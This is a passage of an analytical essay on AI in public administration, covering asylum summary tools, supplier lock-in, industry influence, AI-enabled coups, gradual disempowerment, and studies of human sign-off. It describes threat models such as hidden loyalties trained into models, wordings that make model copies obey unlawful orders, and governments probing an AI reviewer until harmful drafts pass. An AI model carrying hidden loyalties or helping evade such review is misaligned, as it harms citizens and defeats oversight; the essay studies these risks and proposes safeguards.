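Niu expects the public to hear about fewer AI failures in governments with smoother digital systems, whether or not fewer occur. The test covers ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, with 80 observations, each for one country in one year. It compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries don't affect the result. Niu measures digitisation with a United Nations score for online public services, then checks whether the AI Incident Database, which compiles failures from press reports and other public sources, has any entry for that country in the following year.

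More digitised services were associated with a lower chance of a recorded incident (coefficient -1.004, standard error 0.498). The UN scores online services from 0 to 1, so a country whose score rose by 0.1 was about ten percentage points less likely to have a recorded incident.

This is weak evidence, and Niu presents it only as a plausibility check. The result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so chance alone would produce one this strong between 5 and 10 per cent of the time. A second version of the test reaches the 5 per cent level, but it uses only 48 observations from six countries because it excludes countries that had an incident every year or never had one. The UN also publishes its score only every two years, so the 80 observations contain less information than their number suggests.

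In the main outcome, a year with one incident counts the same as a year with forty. Niu found no link between digitisation and the number of incidents per head, and takes this to mean that digitisation affects whether failures surface at all. That is possible, but if digital administration hides failures, one might expect the number to fall too. The database also covers the failures of private companies, which a government could hardly conceal by digitising its own administration.

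Even a much stronger correlation would leave the problem that the number of failures on record depends on both how many occur and what share becomes public. If a tenth of one country's 100 failures become public, and half of another's 20, both have ten on record, even though the second country is safer and more open.

Niu accepts that the data can't rule out what a defender of technocracy could argue, that highly digitised governments simply catch their mistakes early. But Niu points to two highly digitised countries where harm built up for a long time before it became a public scandal, Australia with its Robodebt scheme and the Netherlands with its childcare benefits. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag parents as fraud risks, partly on the basis of dual nationality. Officials could in theory review the files, but flagged parents found it almost impossible to clear themselves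 of suspicion. These cases prove that a government with no public scandal may still be doing serious harm, but we can't infer from them how often this happens, because we only know about them since they came out.

To separate the two explanations, somebody has to count failures without waiting for complaints. The checks on asylum summaries allow a rough estimate. The Home Office hasn't released the number of summaries the tool produced, but Illingworth estimates about 70,000 in its first four months, based on an average caseload of 17,515 a month. If 22 per cent of those would have failed the checks, as in the sample of 203, more than 15,000 were bad. Over four months, caseworkers reported problems to the dedicated inbox seven times. The sample may not be representative, and some caseworkers probably ignored a bad summary and read the transcript instead. Still, a minister who judged the tool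 by its inbox would have had almost no idea of the problem.

### What suppliers control

In the asylum case, most of the power moved within the Home Office, from caseworkers to the people who designed and tested the tools. OpenAI trained the model, but the department controls the prompt, the library and the pass mark. A supplier has more power when a ministry buys a finished product, because the supplier may then set all three.

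Procurement is the government's best chance to prevent this. Santoro describes it as the point where public authority formally passes into the design of a system, and wants suppliers to prove that they meet the government's limits before they win a contract. That requires the government to treat the deal as a purchase. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, British officials call their partnerships with AI vendors "collaborations", not "procurement", because they plan to scale the tools up rather than use them off the shelf. The government has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its Consult tool, which sorts responses to public consultations, runs on GPT-4o. A collaboration may not involve the specification and competing bids that a purchase normally does, so officials may not have to write down what they want.

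Secrecy makes it harder to find out what the government has agreed to. Companies treat their training data and methods as trade secrets, so a ministry may be unable to tell whether an answer reflects the evidence or how the supplier tuned the model. Governments also withhold information. British officials routinely cite national security to refuse requests for information about AI in the immigration system or to redact their responses, according to Open Rights Group's *New report*.

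Leaving a supplier is also expensive. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so a department that switches has to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and retrain its staff. The cost grows as staff forget how to do the work unaided. An office that loses 42 per cent of its decision-makers a year may soon have few who have ever prepared a case without the summaries. The supplier can then raise its prices, or change its model in ways the department dislikes, without much fear of losing the contract.

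Suppliers also write rules for how their models behave, such as OpenAI's public Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the revised Spec, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. Much of this is sensible, and publishing it lets outsiders criticise it. But where a ministry's instructions don't cover a case, the model is supposed to use judgement that the company has shaped, and OpenAI can revise the document without any parliament's approval.

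In 2023 an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to policies that barred the use of its technology for "high-risk government decisionmaking", including on migration and asylum, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. By 2026 OpenAI's GPT-4o was summarising British asylum interviews. OpenAI, which interprets its own policies, may have changed the rule since then, or it may not regard a summary as decision-making.

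### Industry influence on AI policy

Companies also try to shape the rules that governments write for them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly about the United States. The experts brought up four channels of influence most often:

- Agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews). Companies frame the debate, for example by arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race.
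- Advocacy (13). This covers lobbying, private meetings and dinners.
- Academic capture (10). Companies fund research centres and provide the computing power that academics need, which can steer what they study.
- Information management (9). Companies withhold important facts about their models or publicise only flattering uses. One example was how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

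Agenda-setting includes choosing how to measure harm and fairness, which is an important choice for expert models. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating the military over its own statistics, because the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more. A ministry is at the same disadvantage when it lets a supplier propose the accuracy test for the supplier's own model.

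Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They also worried more about weak rules, or none, than about big companies using strict rules to keep out competitors. The counts measure how many interviews raised a channel, not its influence, and the interviewer showed the experts a list of channels, which probably prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues approached nobody working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews also predate most of the government systems in use by late 2026. Since then, as Privacy International notes, the US and increasingly the UK have become customers and business partners of AI companies. A government that relies on a company's model every day has more to lose by regulating that company strictly.

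### The comparison with human officials

Arguably, none of this is new. The Ming secretaries were human, and ministers have always depended on officials who choose the evidence, frame the options and write the drafts. Software can record what it did, while an official who leaves out an inconvenient report usually leaves no trace. The Home Office logs every question that caseworkers put to the policy search tool and can audit the logs, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Testers can also run the same transcript through a model a hundred times, or change the claimant's nationality to see how the output changes, which they can't do with an official.

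This may be the best argument for using models in government, and it is a good one. But the logs have to contain the right things, and somebody has to read them. A log of questions doesn't record which documents the search passed over, so Niu wants systems to list those too, with the reason for excluding each. Outsiders also need enough access to run the tests. Illingworth ran the asylum prompt a hundred times, but he had to reconstruct it first, so he was testing his own guess at what the Home Office uses.

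Human officials also differ from one another, which makes their mistakes easier to notice. If one caseworker keeps overlooking evidence of domestic violence, a colleague who handles similar claims may notice the difference. When every caseworker relies on the same prompt and model, they may all overlook that evidence without anyone noticing. A minister can still ask another department for a second opinion, but it is less useful if both departments prepared their advice with the same model.

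## How an AI-run administration can serve an authoritarian government

A government whose departments all rely on the same model may suit a leader who wants obedience. AI can draw power away from elected leaders, but it could also strengthen a leader at everyone else's expense, in two ways. First, it can do work that rulers have always needed people to do, and people can refuse. Second, a new government can inherit an AI review process from its predecessor and learn what it approves.

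### People who can refuse

Every ruler depends on other people to carry out orders, and those people can resist. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. Most resistance is less dramatic. An official can ask for an order in writing, take three weeks over a one-week job, or call a journalist.

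Officials and soldiers who refuse orders often fail to stop a ruler. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the army replaced him and went ahead. But the risk of refusal limits what a ruler can order, and a plan that needs many people is hard to keep secret. As an invented example, suppose each official independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking an illegal plan. A plan that needs 5,000 officials then has a 99 per cent chance of leaking. If AI does most of the work and only 50 officials are needed, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

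Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could weaken this check enough to allow an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize power without the broad cooperation that past coups needed. They describe three risks:

- A leader fills the army and civil service with AI systems that are loyal to him personally, and not to the law or the office he holds.
- Somebody, perhaps an insider at the developer, trains a hidden loyalty into a model, and the government adopts it without knowing whom it will obey.
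- A few people get exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

For an AI-run administration, loyalty to the leader personally is probably the most relevant of these, because a head of government can usually decide lawfully which systems the civil service uses. Each purchase of an AI system could look like modernisation until the leader gives an order that human officials would have refused.

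This is a forecast, since nobody has yet taken over a country this way, and an AI that can summarise files and draft rules is still far from able to replace an army. The plan is also risky for the plotters, because a leader who replaces people with AI has few people left to check it. If the AI's training has gone wrong, he could lose power to it.

### Citizens the state no longer needs

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that nobody has to plot. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps more because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocracies faced this pressure, which the paper partly credits for the transitions to democracy in South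 Korea and Taiwan.

AI could weaken that dependence in several ways. If AI systems do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from the profits they generate, and a government will lose little by neglecting its schools. If they also do the policing, the government will have less need to keep police officers and their families on its side. Automation could also remove the discretion officials have always had to show some mercy when applying the law to individual cases.

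This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. States will adopt AI because their rivals do, it costs less than staff, and it offers more control. Kulveit and colleagues point out that software that works as intended doesn't build up its own power base, take bribes or challenge authority on principle. The result could look good for a while, with less crime, better services and regular elections, but the winners of those elections would have less and less reason to care what voters want.

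The main real-world comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such a state can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison, but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The Gulf monarchies suggest that a rich state may look after its citizens quite well and still give them little say. Norway, by contrast, was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So the timing may matter a great deal, and countries that already have strong institutions may cope better with AI revenue.

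The same paper proposes that governments tax AI use, and that they pass the tax before they lose the incentive to care about citizens. The tax would help people who lose their wages, but it may not keep that incentive in place. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a government becomes the main distributor of wealth from AI, citizens will depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The power to stop citizens' income would also give the government leverage that it lacks when it lives off their taxes.

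### Who would lose power, and how fast

Davidson, who co-wrote the argument about coups, set out his doubts about this slower process in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He accepts that states could lose their reason to serve ordinary people, but doubts that everybody would lose power. If AI systems do what their owners want, he argues, the people who own capital or hold high office will keep both, and truthful AI advisers can warn them if they are about to lose control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

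This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it does little to address the risk of authoritarian government. A country where a few officials and owners hold all the power is authoritarian, whether or not they planned it.

Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, but that depends on whom the AI is aligned with. A system that perfectly follows a president's wishes is well aligned from the president's point of view, but a would-be dictator needs the same kind of system.

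His remaining objection is that a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it develops, which gives people time to respond, with AI to help them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that holds them back, so society in these accounts slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks this is unrealistic because people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes a sound bank fail. Similarly, the expectation that AI will make workers irrelevant could start a major political conflict long before AI can do so.

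Both are right that the decline isn't automatic, and Jedlička's point matters more because it identifies who would have to stop it. But protest works best while the state still needs the protesters. A national strike today would stop trains, hospitals and tax offices. If software ran most of those, the same strike would disrupt the government much less, and better surveillance might let the police arrest the organisers beforehand. The people who benefit from the change would also have no reason to help stop it. So citizens might have decades to respond, but they would have real leverage only in the early years, when the problem still looks small.

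Losing people who can refuse orders would be most dangerous in the armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will keep replacing operators with faster and cheaper systems until operations are too complex for people to oversee. It argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI can leave room for the same kind of disobedience. It also suggests that each country insist that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons. That makes sense between nuclear powers, because either could be destroyed by the other's mistake. It would do less to protect people whose own government automates the police, because foreign rivals have little reason to object.

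### Models that refuse unlawful orders

If human refusal is disappearing, one remedy is to build refusal into the AI systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that governments and developers make these systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and test them for hidden loyalties. A model could in some ways be better at refusing than a soldier, because it has no family for the secret police to threaten and no general can promote it for going along. But thousands of copies of a model share the same weaknesses. A ruler who finds a wording that gets one copy to obey an order can use it on all of them, whereas the hardliners in Moscow would have had to win over each unit separately.

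The proposal also needs somebody to define "unlawful", and every candidate has problems.

The executive could have its own lawyers interpret the rule, but then the leader whom the rule should restrain would be interpreting it. The US instruction behind SweetREX already works this way, since it lets agency heads decide which rules are unlawful.

AI developers already decide what their models will refuse, and they could also decide which government orders the models refuse. This would give a private company a veto over an elected government, possibly on matters where lawyers disagree. The company could use the same power to block a dictator's orders or a lawful nationalisation of its own data centres.

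Courts have the best claim to decide, since interpreting the law is their job. But a court may take months to rule, while a model has to respond at once, and a leader who is dismantling a democracy has often filled the courts with allies.

Even an AI model that always followed the law could serve an authoritarian government, because oppressive orders can be lawful. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's warning that law "can legalise what to all intents and purposes remains arbitrary action". Veitch's example is that until the 1990s English law did not hold a husband accountable for raping his wife. If a parliament gives the president power to detain anyone for any reason, the detentions are legal, and a law-following model would help to carry them out.

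A narrower rule might work better. Military law in many countries holds soldiers responsible for obeying manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but doesn't expect them to settle hard legal questions in the field. Developers could similarly train models to refuse a short list of clear abuses, such as falsifying election results or ignoring a final court judgment, and to report doubtful orders to a court or a parliamentary committee. This rule would leave much less to define. It would still depend on who controls the model's training, because a government that runs and tunes its own models could train the refusals out.

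It would also do nothing about an abuse that nobody can call manifestly unlawful, which is the kind that a careful government would choose.

### Learning what passes review

Many modern leaders who weaken democracy stay formally within the law and look for actions that a reviewer will approve. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) argues that the procedures a well-meaning government adopts to keep its AI under control can make it easier for a later government to find such actions.

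A language model might give a draft decision an 83 per cent chance of being lawful, but an office can't act on a probability alone. It needs a cut-off, standard reasons and rules for exceptions, so that every draft either passes or gets flagged. These rules let auditors check the system. They also keep the line between passing and failing stable enough for someone to learn where it is. Peterson calls that line the "alignment surface", a term that doesn't refer to whether the AI shares human values.

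In a hypothetical case, a new government wants to silence charities that criticise it, and it inherits an AI system that reviews draft rules for legal problems. The system flags a rule that names the charities for discrimination, and a rule against "political communication" for vagueness. On the twentieth attempt, officials submit a rule that shortens the deadline for filing accounts and removes tax relief from any charity that misses it. They have worked out that small campaigning groups will miss it most often. The system passes this version, and the government can cite the clean review if anyone complains.

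A government could try the same thing with human reviewers, but they might recognise the nineteenth draft as a version of the first, disagree with each other, or tell a reporter. Peterson acknowledges that human discretion can also help a leader, who may find an official willing to bend the rules. But a trick that works on one official may fail on the next, whereas a standard process can be tricked the same way across the country.

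Peterson turns this into a mathematical model with four main ingredients:

- Scale, *x*, is the share of official activity that goes through AI-assisted review, from 0 to 1.
- Codification, *s*, is how far an institution has turned review into fixed, repeatable criteria that give the same answer each time, also from 0 to 1.
- Baseline vulnerability, *m*, is the risk that exists even without the standardised system.
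- Exploitability, *h*, is how much extra risk comes from running a codified system at scale.

Safeguards (*r*) reduce *h*, and in Peterson's full version they also reduce *m*. There are three kinds. The first limits how many drafts political leaders can put through review. The second separates the people who evaluate drafts from those who carry out policy, so that a minister's staff can't practise on the reviewer. The third gives people a quick way to challenge a harmful decision and have a court or agency reverse it.

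Limiting the number of drafts a leader can submit can greatly reduce the chance that a harmful one passes review. Suppose, for illustration, that each draft has a 1 per cent chance of both passing review and doing lasting harm. A leader who can submit 50 drafts has about a 39 per cent chance of getting at least one such draft through, compared with about 5 per cent for a leader limited to five.

Across the whole administration, the probability that an authoritarian government finds a harmful action that passes review is:

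*p* = 1 − exp(−(*m* + *h* × *x* × *s*))

The part in the inner brackets can be read as the average number of successful abuses the government would find. If these abuses turn up independently of each other, the chance of finding none is exp(−that number), and *p* is the chance of finding at least one. Scale and codification multiply because a reviewer is of little use to a leader if it handles few decisions or gives unpredictable answers.

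### A worked example

Suppose a parliament wants to keep *p* below some limit. Rearranging the formula shows how much official activity it can safely put through the system:

1. At the limit, exp(−(*m* + *hxs*)) = 1 − *p*.
2. Taking logarithms gives *m* + *hxs* = −ln(1 − *p*).
3. So the critical scale is *x* = (−ln(1 − *p*) − *m*) / (*hs*).

The numbers in this example are invented. If the limit is 30 per cent (*p* = 0.3), with *m* = 0.05, *h* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.7, then −ln(1 − *p*) is about 0.357. Subtracting *m* leaves 0.307, and dividing that by *hs* = 0.56 gives a critical scale of about 0.55. The risk therefore exceeds the limit once more than about 55 per cent of official activity goes through the system.

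If better safeguards halve *h* to 0.4 and everything else stays the same, the critical scale rises to about 1.1. No government can put more than all of its activity through the system, so none can reach that scale.

| Share of official activity under AI review | Risk with *h* = 0.8 | Risk with *h* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 25% | 17% | 11% |
| 50% | 28% | 17% |
| 75% | 37% | 23% |
| 100% | 46% | 28% |

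The entry "never reaches the limit" in the last row may mean little, because the risk with the better safeguards and full deployment is 28 per cent, only just below the limit. If parliament had chosen a limit of 20 per cent, the critical scale would be about 62 per cent even with those safeguards.

These risks also apply only to a country that already has an authoritarian government. If the chance of getting one were 10 per cent, a 30 per cent risk would become 3 per cent overall. Whether that is acceptable depends on the benefits the system delivers in the meantime, which Peterson's model includes in a government's decision about how much AI to adopt.

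In practice *x* and *s* tend to rise together. An office that sends one case in ten to a human reviewer can manage the 1,000 reviews that 10,000 cases require, but 500,000 cases would require 50,000. It will probably settle more borderline cases with fixed rules instead. Doubling both scale and codification quadruples the extra exposure, *hxs*.

Governments usually adopt AI systems before they set up safeguards. A ministry under pressure to cut costs can expand its use of AI quickly, while independent reviewers need a statute, a budget and trained staff. Peterson therefore expects a temporary crisis to push some governments past the critical scale, and later governments may not fully undo the expansion.

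### Why codification first protects and may later harm

Codified rules still have an advantage over vague ones, because they make it harder for an authoritarian government to break the law openly. If an office must record every decision and give reasons for it, a minister who orders it to reject every applicant from an opposition district will leave evidence.

Peterson assumes that this protection has diminishing returns. The first clear rules and records expose the most blatant abuses, and later ones mostly add detail. Meanwhile, each increase in codification makes the reviewer more predictable. Another invented example combines the two effects, with 55 per cent of official activity under review, *m* still at 0.05 and *h* still at 0.8.

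| | No codification | Half codified | Fully codified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open abuse succeeds | 50% | 15% | 10% |
| Abuse that passes review succeeds | 5% | 24% | 39% |
| At least one succeeds | 52% | 35% | 45% |

Halfway codification cuts the total risk from 52 to 35 per cent because it makes open abuse much harder. Full codification raises the risk to 45 per cent, because there is little open abuse left to prevent and the government now has a very predictable reviewer to study. Further codification becomes harmful once it adds more risk through predictability than it removes by exposing open abuse. This happens at a lower level of codification when scale is large and safeguards are weak.

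Codification reduces risk when it creates records that let outsiders see what happened, but it increases risk when it fixes criteria that let insiders predict the result. The same reform often does both, but someone designing a system can separate them. An agency could keep a full record of every draft and give it to auditors, while refusing to let a minister's office test unlimited versions against the reviewer.

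One objection is that better rules also leave fewer unclear cases for an abusive government to exploit. Peterson accepts this, and shows in an appendix that the harmful effect shrinks or disappears if codification removes ambiguity fast enough. That seems plausible for a subject like filing deadlines, but less likely for "national security" or "the public interest", where people disagree about what the words ought to mean and more detailed drafting won't settle the disagreement.

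The formula also errs in the opposite direction, because it treats weaknesses in different agencies as separate. Agencies that share a supplier, a model or a set of guidelines will share weaknesses too, so a trick that works in the tax office may work in the licensing office.

All of this is theory, and no one has measured *m*, *h* or the point at which codification starts to do harm. Peterson assumes that predictable reviewers are easier to exploit, so the formula can't prove that codified review is dangerous, but working out the consequences of that assumption gives researchers predictions to test. After a change of government, agencies with more standardised AI review should see more actions that opponents contest even though they pass every procedure. The effect should be strongest where leaders can test drafts quickly, and weak where AI only gives advice. If the pattern doesn't appear,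 the theory is probably wrong. A good test may not be possible for some time, because most of the new systems still only advise or draft.

### Six systems in use

Evidence on how governments already use AI for authoritarian ends comes from simpler systems. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six such systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They used procurement notices, audits, leaked material, journalism and official statements to follow each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state. At each stage they looked for features that support authoritarian practices, such as arresting people before they have done anything or keeping safeguards that exist only on paper. They expected these features to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both.

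Moscow's Sfera system shows most directly how AI can replace people. The city introduced it as a convenient way to pay for the metro by facial recognition. By 2022, according to reports that Sania and colleagues cite, police had used the system to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Without the cameras, police would have needed many officers or informers to find those people in the crowd. Many former protesters also said that police arrested them before major holidays, when there had been no protest. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data could not protect residents, because it exempts law enforcement and the security services.

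In Xinjiang, in western China, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines medical, location, biometric and communications data on the Uyghur minority. The cameras that feed it use advanced image recognition, but investigators found that simple rules determined who was detained. So a state can do enormous harm with AI far below expert level. It may need only centralized data and police willing to act on it.

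The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza as possible targets, with an error rate of about 10 per cent. The military said analysts checked each target against international law and its own rules. Investigative reports said analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one and checked only that the target was male. Israel is a democracy. If the reports are accurate, the analysts who could have refused were still there but had stopped using their judgement.

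The American and British systems are less extreme. Flock Safety, a private company, operates number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 US cities. Police have to record a reason for each search, but investigations found that many reasons were too vague for a useful audit. Informal sharing has also let federal agencies get around state limits on the data. At least 13 British police forces use vans with live facial recognition, under a patchwork of guidance that leaves operators a lot of discretion.

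Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud, is the only one of the six systems that officials formally shut down. Tests found it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or had non-Western nationalities, and that it performed worse than the existing process. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, although nobody has confirmed this. The other four are expanding.

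These cases make it hard to argue that democracies are immune, but they don't show how often AI leads to authoritarian practices. Sania and colleagues chose systems used for surveillance, policing or information control and searched them for harmful features, leaving protective ones for later research, so they were likely to find some harmful features. The same feature can also have very different effects in different places. Combining databases is more dangerous in Xinjiang, where no independent court can order the police to stop, than in a British city. None of the six cases tests Peterson's theory, because a test would have to compare what happened before and after a new government took over.

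Amsterdam is still an encouraging example because the city ran a trial, let outsiders evaluate it and acted on the result. But it is only one case, and the city had less to lose by stopping than a government that relies on a system to find its opponents.

### Whether AI makes authoritarian states less secure

Veitch argues that autonomous AI will eventually weaken authoritarian states. Such states depend on the threat of punishment, but nobody can imprison an AI agent or frighten it into a confession. They also depend on loyalty, and a model can only imitate loyalty to the nation or the party. AI agents can copy themselves and move across borders, so they are hard for any security service to contain. Many authoritarian governments also justify their rule by delivering economic growth. If AI provides that growth while making workers unnecessary, these governments will face many redundant and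 angry citizens.

The points about punishment and loyalty apply only if AI systems act independently of the people who deploy them. A ruler who controls a system doesn't need it to be loyal in the human sense. If he doesn't fully control it, he has a serious problem, and dismissing the human officials who might have noticed it would make it worse. So Veitch's argument is more convincing about a future government run by autonomous agents than about systems like Sfera.

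Veitch's point about redundant citizens starts from the same premise as the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, but they conclude that a state could safely ignore people it no longer needs. Who is right depends largely on whether automated surveillance and policing can contain mass unrest, which no government has yet had to test. Even if Veitch is right, the people living under these governments may not benefit for a long time, because rulers who feel insecure often become more repressive.

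## Human sign-off: what it asks of reviewers and how they perform

The analysts who checked Lavender's targets could reject them. Human sign-off gives an official a similar power over a fraud score or a draft decision. It prevents a bad decision only if the official can notice a mistake, knows enough to recognize the right answer, has time to work it out, and can override the model without suffering for it.

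A reviewer who lacks the knowledge, time or freedom to overrule a model will often sign off on its decision. Suppose a model has counted a claimant's birthday money as monthly income. If the benefits officer isn't sure how the rules treat gifts, she will probably assume that the model is right. If she is sure, but has forty cases left to finish by five o'clock and a manager who queries every override, she may sign anyway.

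### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many that governments use for benefits, asylum and policing. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload.

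Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for these uses in August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that the EU published an amending regulation on 24 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

English law may already require more than a signature. In a 1976 case, the education secretary had ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with comprehensive schools because he doubted that it could select pupils for its grammar schools in time. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and the judges found that he hadn't established whether the council could make the selection without them. Since then, a public decision-maker has had to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

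Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies this Tameside duty to AI. Huq argues that if a model materially influences a decision, officials should look into whether the model is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. The more they rely on it, the more they should find out. This would fill a gap, since the specific British safeguards for automated decisions, in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement.

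The duty is fairly weak, though. Courts let public bodies decide how far to inquire, and step in only if no reasonable body could have thought that it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested closer scrutiny where AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq thinks the existing test can cope, because a body that relies heavily on a model may be unable to decide rationally without knowing how reliable the model is. Either way, the duty makes more sense for a department than for a caseworker, who can't test a model between interviews. If Huq is right, the Home Office might have to explain why it could still rely on asylum summaries when its own specialists failed 45 of 203 of them.

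Rules about human oversight were common before the AI Act. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can get around by having someone click "approve". Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion. Seven called for "meaningful" human input, but none defined the word precisely.

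Green's main complaint was that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people could do what the rules required. Most of the research suggested they couldn't. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from algorithmic advice, but mainly to detain defendants the algorithm had recommended for release.

### A reviewer's working day

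An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose she has to review 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If 4 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, she sees 16 wrong ones a day. If she catches 30 per cent of those, she stops about five and approves about 11. Over 220 working days, she would approve nearly 2,500 wrong recommendations.

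She will also make mistakes of her own. If she wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the 384 good recommendations, she adds nearly eight errors while removing about five, and the office would have done better to accept everything unread. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of good recommendations that she wrongly rejects. In this example, *f* has to be below 1.25 per cent.

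The condition gets harder to meet as the model improves. If only 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer still catches 30 per cent of them, she can reject only about one good recommendation in 330 before her review adds more errors than it removes. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. A reviewer who reliably stops people from being deported to a country where they face torture is worth having, even if she gets some minor cases wrong.

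### When the advice is wrong

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday welfare work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 per cent.

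| | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| Chatbot right 53–73% of the time | 57% |
| Chatbot right 80–93% of the time | 73% |
| Chatbot right 96–100% of the time | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average, and a near-perfect one added 27 percentage points to accuracy. But a wrong suggestion roughly halved caseworkers' accuracy compared with the control group's on the same questions. It cut accuracy most, by about two-thirds, on easy questions, which caseworkers usually got right by themselves. Only four of the questions in that comparison were easy, so the exact figure is uncertain, but caseworkers were clearly giving up answers they would otherwise have got right.

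The caseworkers also had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its actual accuracy and their estimates was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so the experiment measures what people can judge from memory. In an office, a caseworker with more than 72 seconds could check the manual.

Warning reviewers about a system's faults may not help much. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI. Another third got recommendations from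 a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and generic models equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while participants using the generic model discriminated against women and Italians.

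Participants didn't follow either model very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias. But advice that people mostly ignore can still change who gets jobs overall. Participants' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, not on how fair they were. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

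Expertise seems to offer some protection. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They had limited time for half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall, and the researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent, counting only cases in which an expert gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI.

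Time pressure made the errors in such cases larger, because experts leaned on the AI more when they were in a hurry, but it didn't make the cases more frequent. It is unclear how this applies to benefits or asylum decisions, where the answer is often yes or no and can't be slightly wrong. More experienced experts depended less on the AI, so an office full of new recruits may have a bigger problem.

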